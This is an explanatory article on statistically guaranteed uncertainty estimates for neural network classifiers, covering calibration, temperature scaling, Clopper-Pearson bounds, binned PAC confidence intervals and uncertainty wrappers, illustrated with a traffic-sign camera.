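# Statistically Safeguarded Uncertainty Estimates for Deep Neural Networks: Guarantees, Calibration and the Value of Explanations

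## Why does a neural network's own confidence score need a safeguard?

A deep neural network is a computer model with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. These networks recognise objects in camera images, read medical scans and transcribe speech, but they make mistakes. Uncertainty estimation aims to give the probability that each output is wrong. A statistically safeguarded uncertainty estimate replaces that probability with an upper bound, which engineers compute from labelled data and which holds at a stated level of statistical confidence. The subject belongs to safety engineering as well as machine learning, because anyone designing a car that brakes when a network recognises a stop sign has to know how often the network will misread one.

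For conventional safety-critical software, engineers can argue from the specification and the code that a component does what it should. *Uncertainty wrappers*, one of the main methods in this field, were developed because engineers cannot make this argument for machine learning components. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) states that nobody can prove or assume that such a component will be correct in every situation. Some errors will remain, so the safety of the whole system depends on how well its designers can tell where errors are likely.

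### A camera that names traffic signs

A neural network in a car might receive a camera image of a traffic sign and return the sign's name. Researchers often study this task on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) used it to test robustness because a sign's appearance changes with light, weather and viewing angle, even though its shape, colour and symbol make it easy to recognise.

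To estimate the probability that the network is wrong, we first have to define "wrong". A failure mode is a specified way of being wrong. For the sign camera, the obvious one is naming a sign other than the one in the image. Overlooking a sign is a different failure mode with a different probability. So is reading a limit of 30 as a limit of 80, which matters much more than the reverse. An uncertainty estimate is the stated probability that a given output is wrong in the specified way. An estimate of 5% for naming the wrong sign therefore does not include the probability that the camera misses a sign.

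### What the network itself can supply

The cheapest candidate for such an estimate is already there. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the camera knows only three signs, and that for one image the logits for "limit 30", "limit 80" and "no overtaking" are 6, 3 and 1. The softmax values are then 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The network chooses "limit 30", and the largest value, 0.947, is its confidence score. One minus that score, about 5%, is not based on any count of errors, although it looks like an uncertainty estimate. The softmax formula returns numbers that add up to one for any logits, including those from a photograph of a tree. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned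 that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. They sketched a case in which a network assigns a class with probability 1 to an input far from all the training data.

Gal and Ghahramani's own remedy was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, and they proposed leaving it on in operation. The network processes the same image many times with different units switched off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. They proved that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. The approximation is loose in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the random variants all stay close to a single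 solution, so the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data. The dropout rate also sets the size of the estimated uncertainty, although engineers may have chosen it for other reasons. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite a study on finding the direction of a signal in which dropout's intervals contained the true value less often than required.

Deep ensembles combine several whole networks instead of switching off parts of one. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. When the networks disagree, the averaged score falls. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard among such methods, though five networks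 take five times the computation of one. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Agreement among the networks does not measure how often they are wrong. If the training images contain no snow-covered signs, all five may give the same wrong answer when they see one. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, note that ensembles and Bayesian networks come without statistical guarantees. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the probabilities from both dropout and ensembles matched observed errors much less well once the test data differed from the training data.

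### Calibration

A score without a guarantee could still happen to be right, and calibration is the name for being right in this sense. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the class that the network names, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In terms of uncertainty, among all outputs with an estimate $u$, a share $u$ should fail.

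Suppose the sign camera processes 1,000 images and attaches an uncertainty of 5% to 800 of them and 20% to the other 200. If it is calibrated, it misreads about 40 signs in each group. Now suppose it misreads 72 in the first group and 8 in the second. The average uncertainty still matches the overall failure rate of 8%, but the camera is overconfident on the first group, where it fails in 9% of cases, and underconfident on the second, where it fails in 4%. A car that slowed down only for the second group would be slowing down for the images the camera reads more reliably.

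Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds, because it applies only to groups of images. In this example, a camera that attached 8% to every image would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help anyone decide which reading to distrust.

### From overconfident networks to unpredictable ones

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of similar scores) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Across most of their datasets and networks, the error was between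 4% and 10%, and the networks were usually overconfident.

Guo and colleagues explain this overconfidence by how networks learn. Training minimises a penalty, the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Once a big network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, and that extra confidence is not justified on new images. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on the same images grew because the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, and network size cannot be the whole explanation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports a result by Bai and colleagues that even logistic regression, with few parameters and plenty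 of data, is inherently overconfident.

The repair that Guo and colleagues recommended is almost embarrassingly simple. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \sigma(z/T)_k$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images outside the training set. For the sign image above, $T = 2$ lowers the score from 0.947 to 0.77, so the implied uncertainty rises from 5% to 23%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's accuracy does too. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this one parameter cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Nine years later, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents it as the simplest and most effective correction after training. It improves the fit on average, but the same $T$ applies to a sign in fog and a sign at noon, and the corrected score includes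 no margin for the chance that the images used to choose $T$ were unusually easy.

It is no longer safe to assume that neural networks are overconfident, as they were in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer or more accurate image networks were not generally worse calibrated, and identified architecture as a major factor. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three established designs with three that they count as current (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from 2021 and 2022) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with a calibration error of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

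Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the images change. Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures with artificial noise, blur and weather effects at five levels of severity. Such damage lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so the older networks became even more overconfident. The newer ones had been underconfident, so their calibration improved at first. Temperature scaling on clean images had removed that underconfidence, and at the two highest levels of severity the scaled version of EVA had a calibration error 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher than the unscaled one. In the same way, a temperature fitted to signs in clear weather could make calibration worse in a snowstorm. The difference between older and newer networks also did not carry over to medical images. On four sets of these, convolutional networks (the older family of image models) were better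 calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. Ruijs and colleagues compared two older network designs on small pictures of clothing and found that the more accurate one was markedly more overconfident. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) showed that changing only the training penalty can leave a network underconfident, or overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. They also note that researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a network calibrated, and they accept an error below 10% for less critical tasks. If a camera gives an image a 5% chance of failure, an error of about 10 percentage points could mean that the true failure rate is 15%.

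Confidence scores that can be too high or too low are arguably worse than scores that are always too high, because engineers could correct for a consistent bias. Instead, they have to measure the size and direction of the error for each network, using data from the conditions in which it will work.

### A score, a probability and a bound

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "confidence", which has two unrelated meanings. One is the score a network computes for a single image, such as 0.947 for the sign image. This score would be the same if nobody had ever checked the network.

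Suppose engineers collect 200 labelled images with scores close to 0.947, compare the outputs with the true signs, and find 20 misreadings. The observed failure rate is 10%, about twice the 5.3% implied by the score, and it is the natural calibrated estimate for images with scores in this range. It is still an estimate, because another 200 images might have produced 14 misreadings or 27.

An upper bound takes this chance into account. For 20 failures in 200 images, a standard calculation shows that the failure probability is no more than about 14%, at a confidence level of 95%. If the engineers had collected only 20 images and found 2 misreadings, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the bound would rise to about 28%. The confidence level describes the procedure and is unrelated to the network's confidence score. If the engineers drew many fresh calibration sets and computed a bound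 from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true failure probability. Gerber and colleagues call only this kind of uncertainty estimate "dependable". Raising the confidence level to 99% makes the bound larger but doesn't change how often the camera fails.

*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) shows how such bounds on classification probabilities respond to data, using ten real traffic signs from the German benchmark. After 1,000 training images, the lower bound on the probability of the right class barely reached 50%, and the classifier could be trusted on at most one sign. After 10,000 images, it could also identify two others with confidence, but the bounds still allowed no reliable statement about another sign, a difference that a confidence score alone does not show.

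### Three sets of data

A failure rate measured on the training images would be close to zero, because the network has adjusted its weights to those images. Engineers therefore need a separate calibration set of labelled images to compute a temperature or a bound, and a test set, used in neither training nor calibration, to check the result. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and assumed that all three sets came from the same distribution.

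One of their failures shows why the last split, the test set, is needed. Besides temperature scaling, they tried matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits. With 100 classes, they had to fit some 10,000 parameters on 5,000 images. The ResNet's calibration error on the test images rose from 16.5% to 25.5% because the transformation had overfitted the calibration set.

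Guo and colleagues allowed engineers to calibrate a network on the same data they use to tune its settings. This may do little damage when fitting a single temperature, but it is a mistake when computing a bound. If engineers pick the best of twenty candidate networks by their errors on some set of images, the chosen network's failure count on those images is probably too low. Keeping the two sets strictly separate requires more labelled data, which is a problem where labels are scarce. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues raise this objection to all corrections made after training.

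### Inside or outside the network

Softmax scores, dropout and ensembles are in-model estimates, meaning that the model that classifies a traffic sign also estimates how uncertain that classification is. Gerber and colleagues contrast these with outside-model estimates, which come from a separate component that treats the network as a black box. This component can use information that the network never receives, such as rain sensor readings or the car's position. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names two outside-model approaches that can provide statistical guarantees: uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one.

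A separate component is attractive for safety work because an engineer can inspect it and see, for example, that rain and darkness made an uncertainty estimate high. However, a component that uses a list of such factors can separate easy from difficult images only by the factors somebody thought to list and found a way to measure. The network's own score may also react to something nobody foresaw, such as a smear on the lens. Whether the estimate comes from the network or a separate component does not determine whether a guarantee exists. Engineers can group images by softmax score and bound the failure rate within each group, as in the example of the 200 images, and the guarantee is then based on the count of failures in fresh data.

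Counting failures also makes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less pressing than it is elsewhere in the field. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a sign is too dark or too far away for anyone to read, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. As an example of epistemic uncertainty, Maram Akila and Joachim Sicking describe a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time in the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022). Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the distinction is a modelling convention and that the same variability can be classed as either. A bound from counted failures covers both kinds, provided that the calibration set contains the situations in question. If every image in the set was taken in summer, the bound does not extend to signs under snow.

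## How is a confidence bound attached to an uncertainty estimate?

The bound of about 14% for 20 misreadings in 200 images comes from a calculation that the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The calculation uses only the number of images and the number of failures, so it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. It is valid only if engineers drew the images independently of each other, from the conditions in which the camera will work. When the data depend on each other, as neighbouring pixels do, the bound needs extra terms, which *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) derives for image segmentation.

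### From counted failures to an upper bound

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the camera misreads an image drawn at random. In $n$ independent images, the number of failures $S$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P_p(S = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The product $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of $k$ failures and $n-k$ correct readings in one particular order, and the binomial coefficient is the number of possible orders.

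Clopper and Pearson tested every candidate value of $p$ against the observed count. If $p$ were 20%, engineers should expect about 40 failures in 200 images and would almost never see as few as 20. If $p$ were 12%, they would see 20 or fewer more than one time in five, so the data are no argument against 12%. The upper bound $u$ is the highest value that passes the test:

$$u = \max\{\,p : P_p(S \le k) \ge \delta\,\}, \qquad \delta = 1 - CL$$

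$CL$ is the confidence level, and $\delta$ is the error level, which is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. At $\delta = 5\%$, the 20 failures give $u = 14.2\%$.

The guarantee holds because the bound falls below the true value of $p$ only when the observed count $k$ is so low that $P_p(S \le k) < \delta$. If $k^*$ is the highest such count, the bound is wrong exactly when $S \le k^*$, which has probability less than $\delta$. This is true for every $p$, $n$ and network. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) uses the term "conservatively valid" for methods of this kind, which hold at least as often as stated whatever the true probability. Because failures come in whole numbers, the chance of error is usually somewhat below $\delta$, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the resulting intervals are often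 wider than necessary.

A two-sided interval adds a lower limit and divides the error level equally between the two ends:

$$P_{p_L}(S \ge k) = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad P_{p_U}(S \le k) = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

For the same 200 images at 95%, the two-sided interval runs from 6.2% to 15.0%. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound of 14.2% because half of the error level $\delta$ is used for the lower end. An engineer concerned only about understating uncertainty can use all of $\delta$ for the upper bound.

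Nobody has to solve these sums by trial and error. Imagine $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and count those below $p$. That count has the same binomial distribution as the failures. At most $k$ of the numbers lie below $p$ exactly when the $(k+1)$-th smallest does not, and the $(k+1)$-th smallest follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The upper bound is therefore a quantile of that distribution, which any statistics library returns in one call:

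$$u = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

If every image fails, $u$ is 1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided version, with $\delta/2$ at each end and a lower limit of $\text{Beta}^{-1}(\delta/2;\, k,\, n-k+1)$.

### How much error-free images can support

If the camera makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the sum shrinks to one term, $(1-u)^n = \delta$, and the bound is

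$$u = 1 - (1-CL)^{1/n}$$

*Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) applies this formula to 60 repetitions of an experiment and gets an upper limit of about 4.9% at 95% confidence if none of them fails. For the sign camera at 99.9% confidence, 200 error-free images give a bound of 3.4%, and 1,000 give 0.69%. For small bounds, $u$ is close to $-\ln(\delta)/n$, which is about $6.9/n$ at 99.9% confidence and $3.0/n$ at 95%, where $n$ is the number of images. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes only 2.3 times as many images, while a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. A single misreading among the 1,000 images raises the bound from 0.69% to 0.92%.

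A bound of one in a million requires about 6.9 million labelled images without a failure. To have a fair chance of passing this test, the network would need a true failure probability much lower than one in a million. At one in ten million, it would still pass only about half the time.

No other formula can give a lower valid bound for error-free data. Suppose a method gave a bound of 2% for 200 error-free images at the 99.9% level. A camera that fails in 3% of cases has a 0.23% chance of reading all 200 images correctly, and the 2% bound would then be too low. That chance is more than twice the 0.1% permitted at this level. Approximations based on the normal distribution have the same flaw in an extreme form. For zero failures, the textbook interval has zero width, so the upper bound is 0%.

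### One bound for each group of scores

A single bound for the whole camera would give every sign the same uncertainty. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, computed separate bounds for groups of images with similar confidence scores. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a learning theory term for results that are close to the truth with high probability.

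The procedure of Park and colleagues works on a trained network without changing it, even if the network is badly calibrated. Engineers divide the range of scores into $K$ bins, for example twenty of equal width, without using the calibration data. They then run the network on the calibration set and assign each image to a bin by its largest softmax value. For each bin, they count the correct and incorrect outputs and compute a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, using an error level of $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. In operation, the system finds the bin for a new image's score and returns the stored interval, which takes almost no computing time. The intervals are for the probability that the output is correct, so the upper bound on the uncertainty is one minus the interval's lower end.

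Write $c_k$ for the true probability that an output in bin $k$ is correct, and $Z$ for the calibration set. Park and colleagues proved that

$$P_Z\big(c_k \in [\underline{c}_k, \overline{c}_k] \;\text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

All $K$ intervals are therefore correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Each interval misses with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the chance that any of them misses is at most $K \cdot \delta/K = \delta$. Park and colleagues describe this proof as exploiting the independence of the bins, but the union bound does not require independence.

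### Why the error level has to be divided

Suppose engineers bound each of 100 bins at 99.9% without dividing the 0.1% error probability among them. Each bound then has up to a 0.1% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 10%. The car may be relying on such a bound, and nothing in the data shows which one it is.

The same problem arises when engineers compute many bounds and use only the best one. If 100 bins of 200 images each all have a true failure probability of 2%, any one bin has a 1.8% chance of containing no failures. Such a bin gets an uncorrected 95% bound of 1.5%, which is too low. The chance that at least one of the 100 bins contains no failures is 83%, so an engineer who picks the bin with the lowest bound as the most trustworthy will most likely pick one whose bound is wrong. Dividing the 5% error level by 100 raises the bound for a bin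 without failures to 3.7%, and the guarantee then holds whichever bin the engineer picks.

Dividing the error level among the bins loosens the bounds less than one might expect. The following table gives the one-sided bound for a bin without failures when a calibration set of 20,000 images is split equally among the bins. All bounds in a row hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

| Number of bins | Images per bin | Error level per bin | Upper bound with no failures |
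|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.035% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.02% | 0.21% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.001% | 5.6% |

The last bound is about 160 times the first, almost entirely because each bin has a hundredth as many images. Dividing $\delta$ accounts for a factor of only about 1.7, because $\delta$ enters the bound through its logarithm. Without that division, the last bound would be 3.4%. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same trade-off for calibration without bounds, where too few bins make the predictions uninformative, but the squared calibration error grows almost in proportion to the number of bins.

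### Tests on photographs and a fast cascade

Park and colleagues first tested the intervals on ImageNet with a 101-layer ResNet. They used 20,000 calibration images, 10,000 test images, 20 bins and an overall confidence level of 99%. The network's own scores had an expected calibration error of 4.79%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.66%, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin, reduced it to 0.99%. In every bin, the Clopper-Pearson interval contained the accuracy on the test images. With 2,000 calibration images instead of 20,000, the intervals were visibly wider.

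Park and colleagues then used the bounds to save computing time. They added an early exit a quarter of the way through the ResNet, where a quick classifier labels an image if its confidence score reaches a threshold; otherwise the full network labels it. A lower threshold saves more time but lets more errors through. They wanted the lowest threshold that, with 99.9% confidence, would add no more than 2 percentage points to the full network's error.

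The added error can come only from images that the quick classifier answers and on which the two classifiers disagree, because elsewhere the cascade gives the same answer as the full network. The bound uses three Clopper-Pearson intervals, each with a third of the error level. They cover the share of such images, the quick classifier's accuracy on them and the full network's accuracy on them. Combining the least favourable ends of these intervals gives an upper limit on the added error, and a search finds the lowest threshold that keeps this limit at or below 2 points.

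The full network misclassified 22.32% of the test images, so the cascade was allowed 24.32%.

| Method | Test error | Operations per image (billions) | GPU time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network alone | 22.32% | 7.83 | 2.95 |
| Cascade, threshold on raw softmax score | 22.34% | 6.60 | 1.78 |
| Cascade, threshold on temperature-scaled score | 22.22% | 6.83 | 1.81 |
| Cascade, histogram binning without a margin | 24.54% | 4.62 | 1.19 |
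| Cascade, Clopper-Pearson bounds | 23.26% | 5.33 | 1.34 |

The bounded cascade needed 32% fewer operations and 54% less GPU time than the full network, but its error was about one percentage point higher. Park and colleagues describe this as a reduction in error, but their figures show an increase. The two thresholds without calibration bins kept the error low but saved less time.

Histogram binning was the fastest method, but it exceeded the limit by 22 images in 10,000. That excess could be an accident of the test set, so this one result is weak evidence. However, a threshold chosen from averages without a margin should exceed the limit about half the time, and Park and colleagues report that the methods without bounds often did so when the permitted error was varied.

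However, their guarantee for the cascade has a gap. They divided the error level among the three intervals but not among the thresholds they searched, and taking the lowest threshold that passes resembles picking the bin with the lowest bound. No further correction would be necessary if the added error and its estimated limit both fell steadily as the threshold rose. The proof doesn't show that they do, and they need not, because the added error is a difference between two error rates.

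### A robot that stops when in doubt

The second application is closer to the braking car. In AI Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, a learned program uses camera images to steer a robot to a goal. The robot often hits furniture, and only about 30% of its runs are safe. Park and colleagues used 500 runs to train a second network that estimates from each image the probability that the robot can no longer stop safely. When this estimate reaches a threshold, the robot brakes.

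A collision now requires the steering program to get into danger and the second network to miss the first dangerous image. The probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most the product of the two probabilities. Park and colleagues used 20,000 further runs to bound each probability, with half of the error level for each, and chose the highest threshold for which the product of the bounds was at most 10%. About 70% of the original runs were unsafe, so the second network could miss roughly one dangerous image in seven and stay within that limit. Searching for the threshold does not invalidate the guarantee here, because raising the threshold can only add misses and so can only raise the bound.

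The robot reached the required safety rate of 90% at a confidence level of 99%. It also reached its goal less often, since it stopped in many runs that the steering program would have continued. A fixed threshold of 0.5 missed the safety target, and setting the threshold equal to the permitted share of unsafe runs failed when that share was 3%. Histogram binning performed about as well as the bounded method, so the bounded method's main benefit in this experiment was its guarantee. The guarantee applies to the simulator, and Park and colleagues did not address the transfer to a real robot.

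### Why the scores have to go into bins

Binning loses information because different scores in the same bin receive the same estimate, as 0.951 and 0.999 do with twenty equal bins. However, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that attaching a bound to each exact score instead cannot work without assumptions about the data. They call a guarantee distribution-free if it holds for any data distribution, as the Clopper-Pearson bound does for independent images.

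The difficulty is that exact scores rarely repeat. Suppose no two images from a camera share a score. In one case, each image fails with probability 50%. In another, the score fully determines whether an image fails, and the failing scores make up half the range, scattered irregularly across it. The calibration set looks the same in both cases because it contains only different scores, about half of them with a failure.

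A valid interval for the failure probability at a new score has to contain 0.5 in the first world. In the second, it has to contain 0 or 1, whichever is the outcome at that score. As the data are no help in telling the worlds apart, the same interval has to do both. If it may miss with probability $\alpha$ in each world, it must contain both values with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, and it is then at least 0.5 wide. The average width is therefore at least

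$$0.5 \times (1 - 2\alpha) = 0.5 - \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$ this is 45 percentage points, and collecting more images does not reduce it.

This result rules out a distribution-free guarantee for temperature scaling and for every other correction that maps different scores to different values. Such corrections can still work well, but any guarantee for them needs an assumption, such as that the failure probability changes smoothly with the score. Binning avoids the problem, even in the second world, because many images share a bin. If half the scores in a bin always fail, the bin's failure probability is 50%, and engineers can measure that by counting failures.

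Gupta and colleagues also proved a bound for all bins at once, with a different formula. For $B$ bins, with $N_b$ images, an observed failure rate $\hat{\pi}_b$ and an observed variance $\hat{V}_b$ in bin $b$, the true rate $\pi_b$ satisfies

$$|\pi_b - \hat{\pi}_b| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}_b \ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

simultaneously for all bins, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It is convenient for proofs but looser than Clopper-Pearson. For 20 bins of 1,000 images without failures, at 99.9%, it gives 3.3%, where the table above has 0.99%.

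Networks give most images a high score, so if bins have equal width, the lower ones can be almost empty, and the upper bound on an empty bin's failure rate is 100%. Gupta and colleagues analysed setting the boundaries so that each bin receives about the same number of images. Engineers use one part of the calibration set to place the boundaries and a separate part to count failures, because boundaries that depend on the counted failures would be another hidden selection. A decision tree can also form bins from readable factors such as fog and distance instead of scores, and engineers can bound the failure rate in each leaf in the same way.

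### An average over the bin

A bound for a bin limits the average failure probability of the images in it. Suppose 1,000 calibration images fall into one bin, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. The camera misreads 9 of the clear images and 41 of the foggy ones. The observed failure rate is 5%, and the one-sided upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 7.5%. This bound is sound for the next image drawn at random from the bin with the same mixture of weather, but the failure rate in fog is around 41%.

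Park and colleagues state their guarantee for every input $x$, but they bound the accuracy over the whole bin that contains $x$. The guarantee therefore covers $K$ averages, one per bin, however many images there are. A useful distribution-free bound for each image is impossible for the same reason as one for each exact score. Gupta and colleagues built on a proof of this by Barber. Separating fog from clear weather would help the driver in this example, but the accuracy for the foggy bin would still be an average over thin and dense fog.

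The bound also limits only the probability of failure, so the failure rate in a particular stretch of driving can exceed it. If a bin's true failure probability is 0.69%, engineers should expect about 7 failures in the next 1,000 images, but they will see 12 or more about one time in twenty.

### Tighter bounds

Within a single bin, the Clopper-Pearson bound leaves little room for improvement. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) compared it with the more general Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities. In one example, Clopper-Pearson gave a smaller margin with 100 samples than Bernstein's inequality did with 250. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reviews exact alternatives that can give even shorter intervals. One is the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, which divides the error level between the two ends in the most favourable way instead of equally.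 This doesn't improve a one-sided bound, because there is only one end.

Sharing data between bins can improve the bounds further. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, assume that images with a higher stated uncertainty never have a lower true failure probability. If the calibration images are sorted by stated uncertainty, the least uncertain image in any block of neighbours is then no more likely to fail than the others. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for the block is therefore also valid for that image and for every image with a lower stated uncertainty. Repeating this for all blocks and keeping the lowest valid bound at each score gives a continuous band without having to choose bins.

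The union correction now has to cover all the blocks. With 5,000 different scores, there are about 12.5 million blocks, each with an upper and a lower bound. At an overall level of 99.9%, each bound gets an error level of about 4 in 100 billion, which makes the bound for an error-free block about 3.5 times as high as without correction. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the bands become usefully narrow only from about 5,000 observations. Using only blocks with boundaries on a fixed grid of scores reduced the correction and even narrowed the band in their simulations, except where the failure probability changed very steeply.

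*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the method from yes-or-no outcomes to counts and amounts, such as insurance claims. It also shows why no set of blocks is best in general: adding a block may tighten the bound in some places, but it increases the correction everywhere.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, criticise the intervals of Gupta and colleagues for needing careful tuning to avoid excessive width. They instead use isotonic regression to fit the best-fitting non-decreasing step function to the outcomes and treat each step as a bin, so the data determine the bins and there are no settings to tune. Their intervals are valid for any finite sample, and under further assumptions on the data, their width shrinks to zero as the calibration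 set grows.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average gap between the score and the true probability over all inputs, rather than making a separate statement about each bin. One of its two methods assumes a limit on how much the true probability can rise and fall as the score increases. The other needs no such assumption but adds a little random noise to each score. The noise makes images with neighbouring scores partly interchangeable, much as they are inside a bin, so the impossibility result no longer applies. In the paper's experiments, the noise hardly affected the classifiers' accuracy. A bound on the overall average is of limited use for a braking decision, since an average gap of 1 percentage point is compatible with a gap of 20 points on one image in twenty.

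## How does an uncertainty wrapper produce estimates that people can read?

An uncertainty wrapper groups images by conditions that people can name, such as rain or darkness, and bounds the model's failure rate in each group. Grouping images by confidence score shows engineers which readings to distrust, but the named conditions also help explain why. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, have developed the method since 2018, when Michael Kläs and A. M. Vollmer sorted the causes of a model's uncertainty into three types. In 2019, Kläs and Lena Sembach introduced the wrapper and its mathematics in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, and in 2020 Kläs and Lisa Jöckel added a framework for building wrappers.

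### Three sources of uncertainty

The three types of uncertainty are model fit, input quality and scope compliance. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) arranges them like the layers of an onion, with model fit at the centre.

Model fit covers errors that come from the network itself, such as those caused by too few training images. Engineers measure it as the overall error rate on test images. Input quality covers the additional errors that occur in poor conditions. If the sign camera misreads 3% of all signs but 12% of those in rain, Kläs would attribute the difference to input quality. Scope compliance concerns whether the network is working in the conditions its makers built and tested it for.

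These conditions, called the target application scope, are limited in time as well as place. One of Kläs's examples is all valid traffic signs in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A car using the network would leave this scope if it were driven in the United States, and would eventually leave it even in Germany, because the country introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

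Kläs also explains why a network may estimate its own uncertainty poorly. Knowing that an image has a low resolution does not help to recognise the sign in it, so training tends to remove this information from the network's calculations. But the information does help to predict errors, and a separate component can keep it.

### How the wrapper fits around the network

The wrapper runs alongside the network and leaves its output unchanged. Its quality model turns sensor signals into quality factors, such as the amount of rain. A decision tree, which Kläs and his colleagues call the quality impact model, turns these factors into an uncertainty estimate that covers model fit and input quality. Two further parts use other signals, such as the car's position, to estimate the probability that the car has left the scope. The wrapper then combines the two estimates.

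Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* illustrates these estimates with three images in which a network has recognised a speed limit of 50. The estimates are upper bounds at a confidence level of 99.99%. On a dry road in Germany, the uncertainty is below 0.2%. In rain of 7 mm per hour at the same place, it is below 1.7%. In New York, the wrapper can only bound it below 100%, which guarantees nothing. A bound of 0.2% at this confidence level requires about 4,600 calibration images with no failures.

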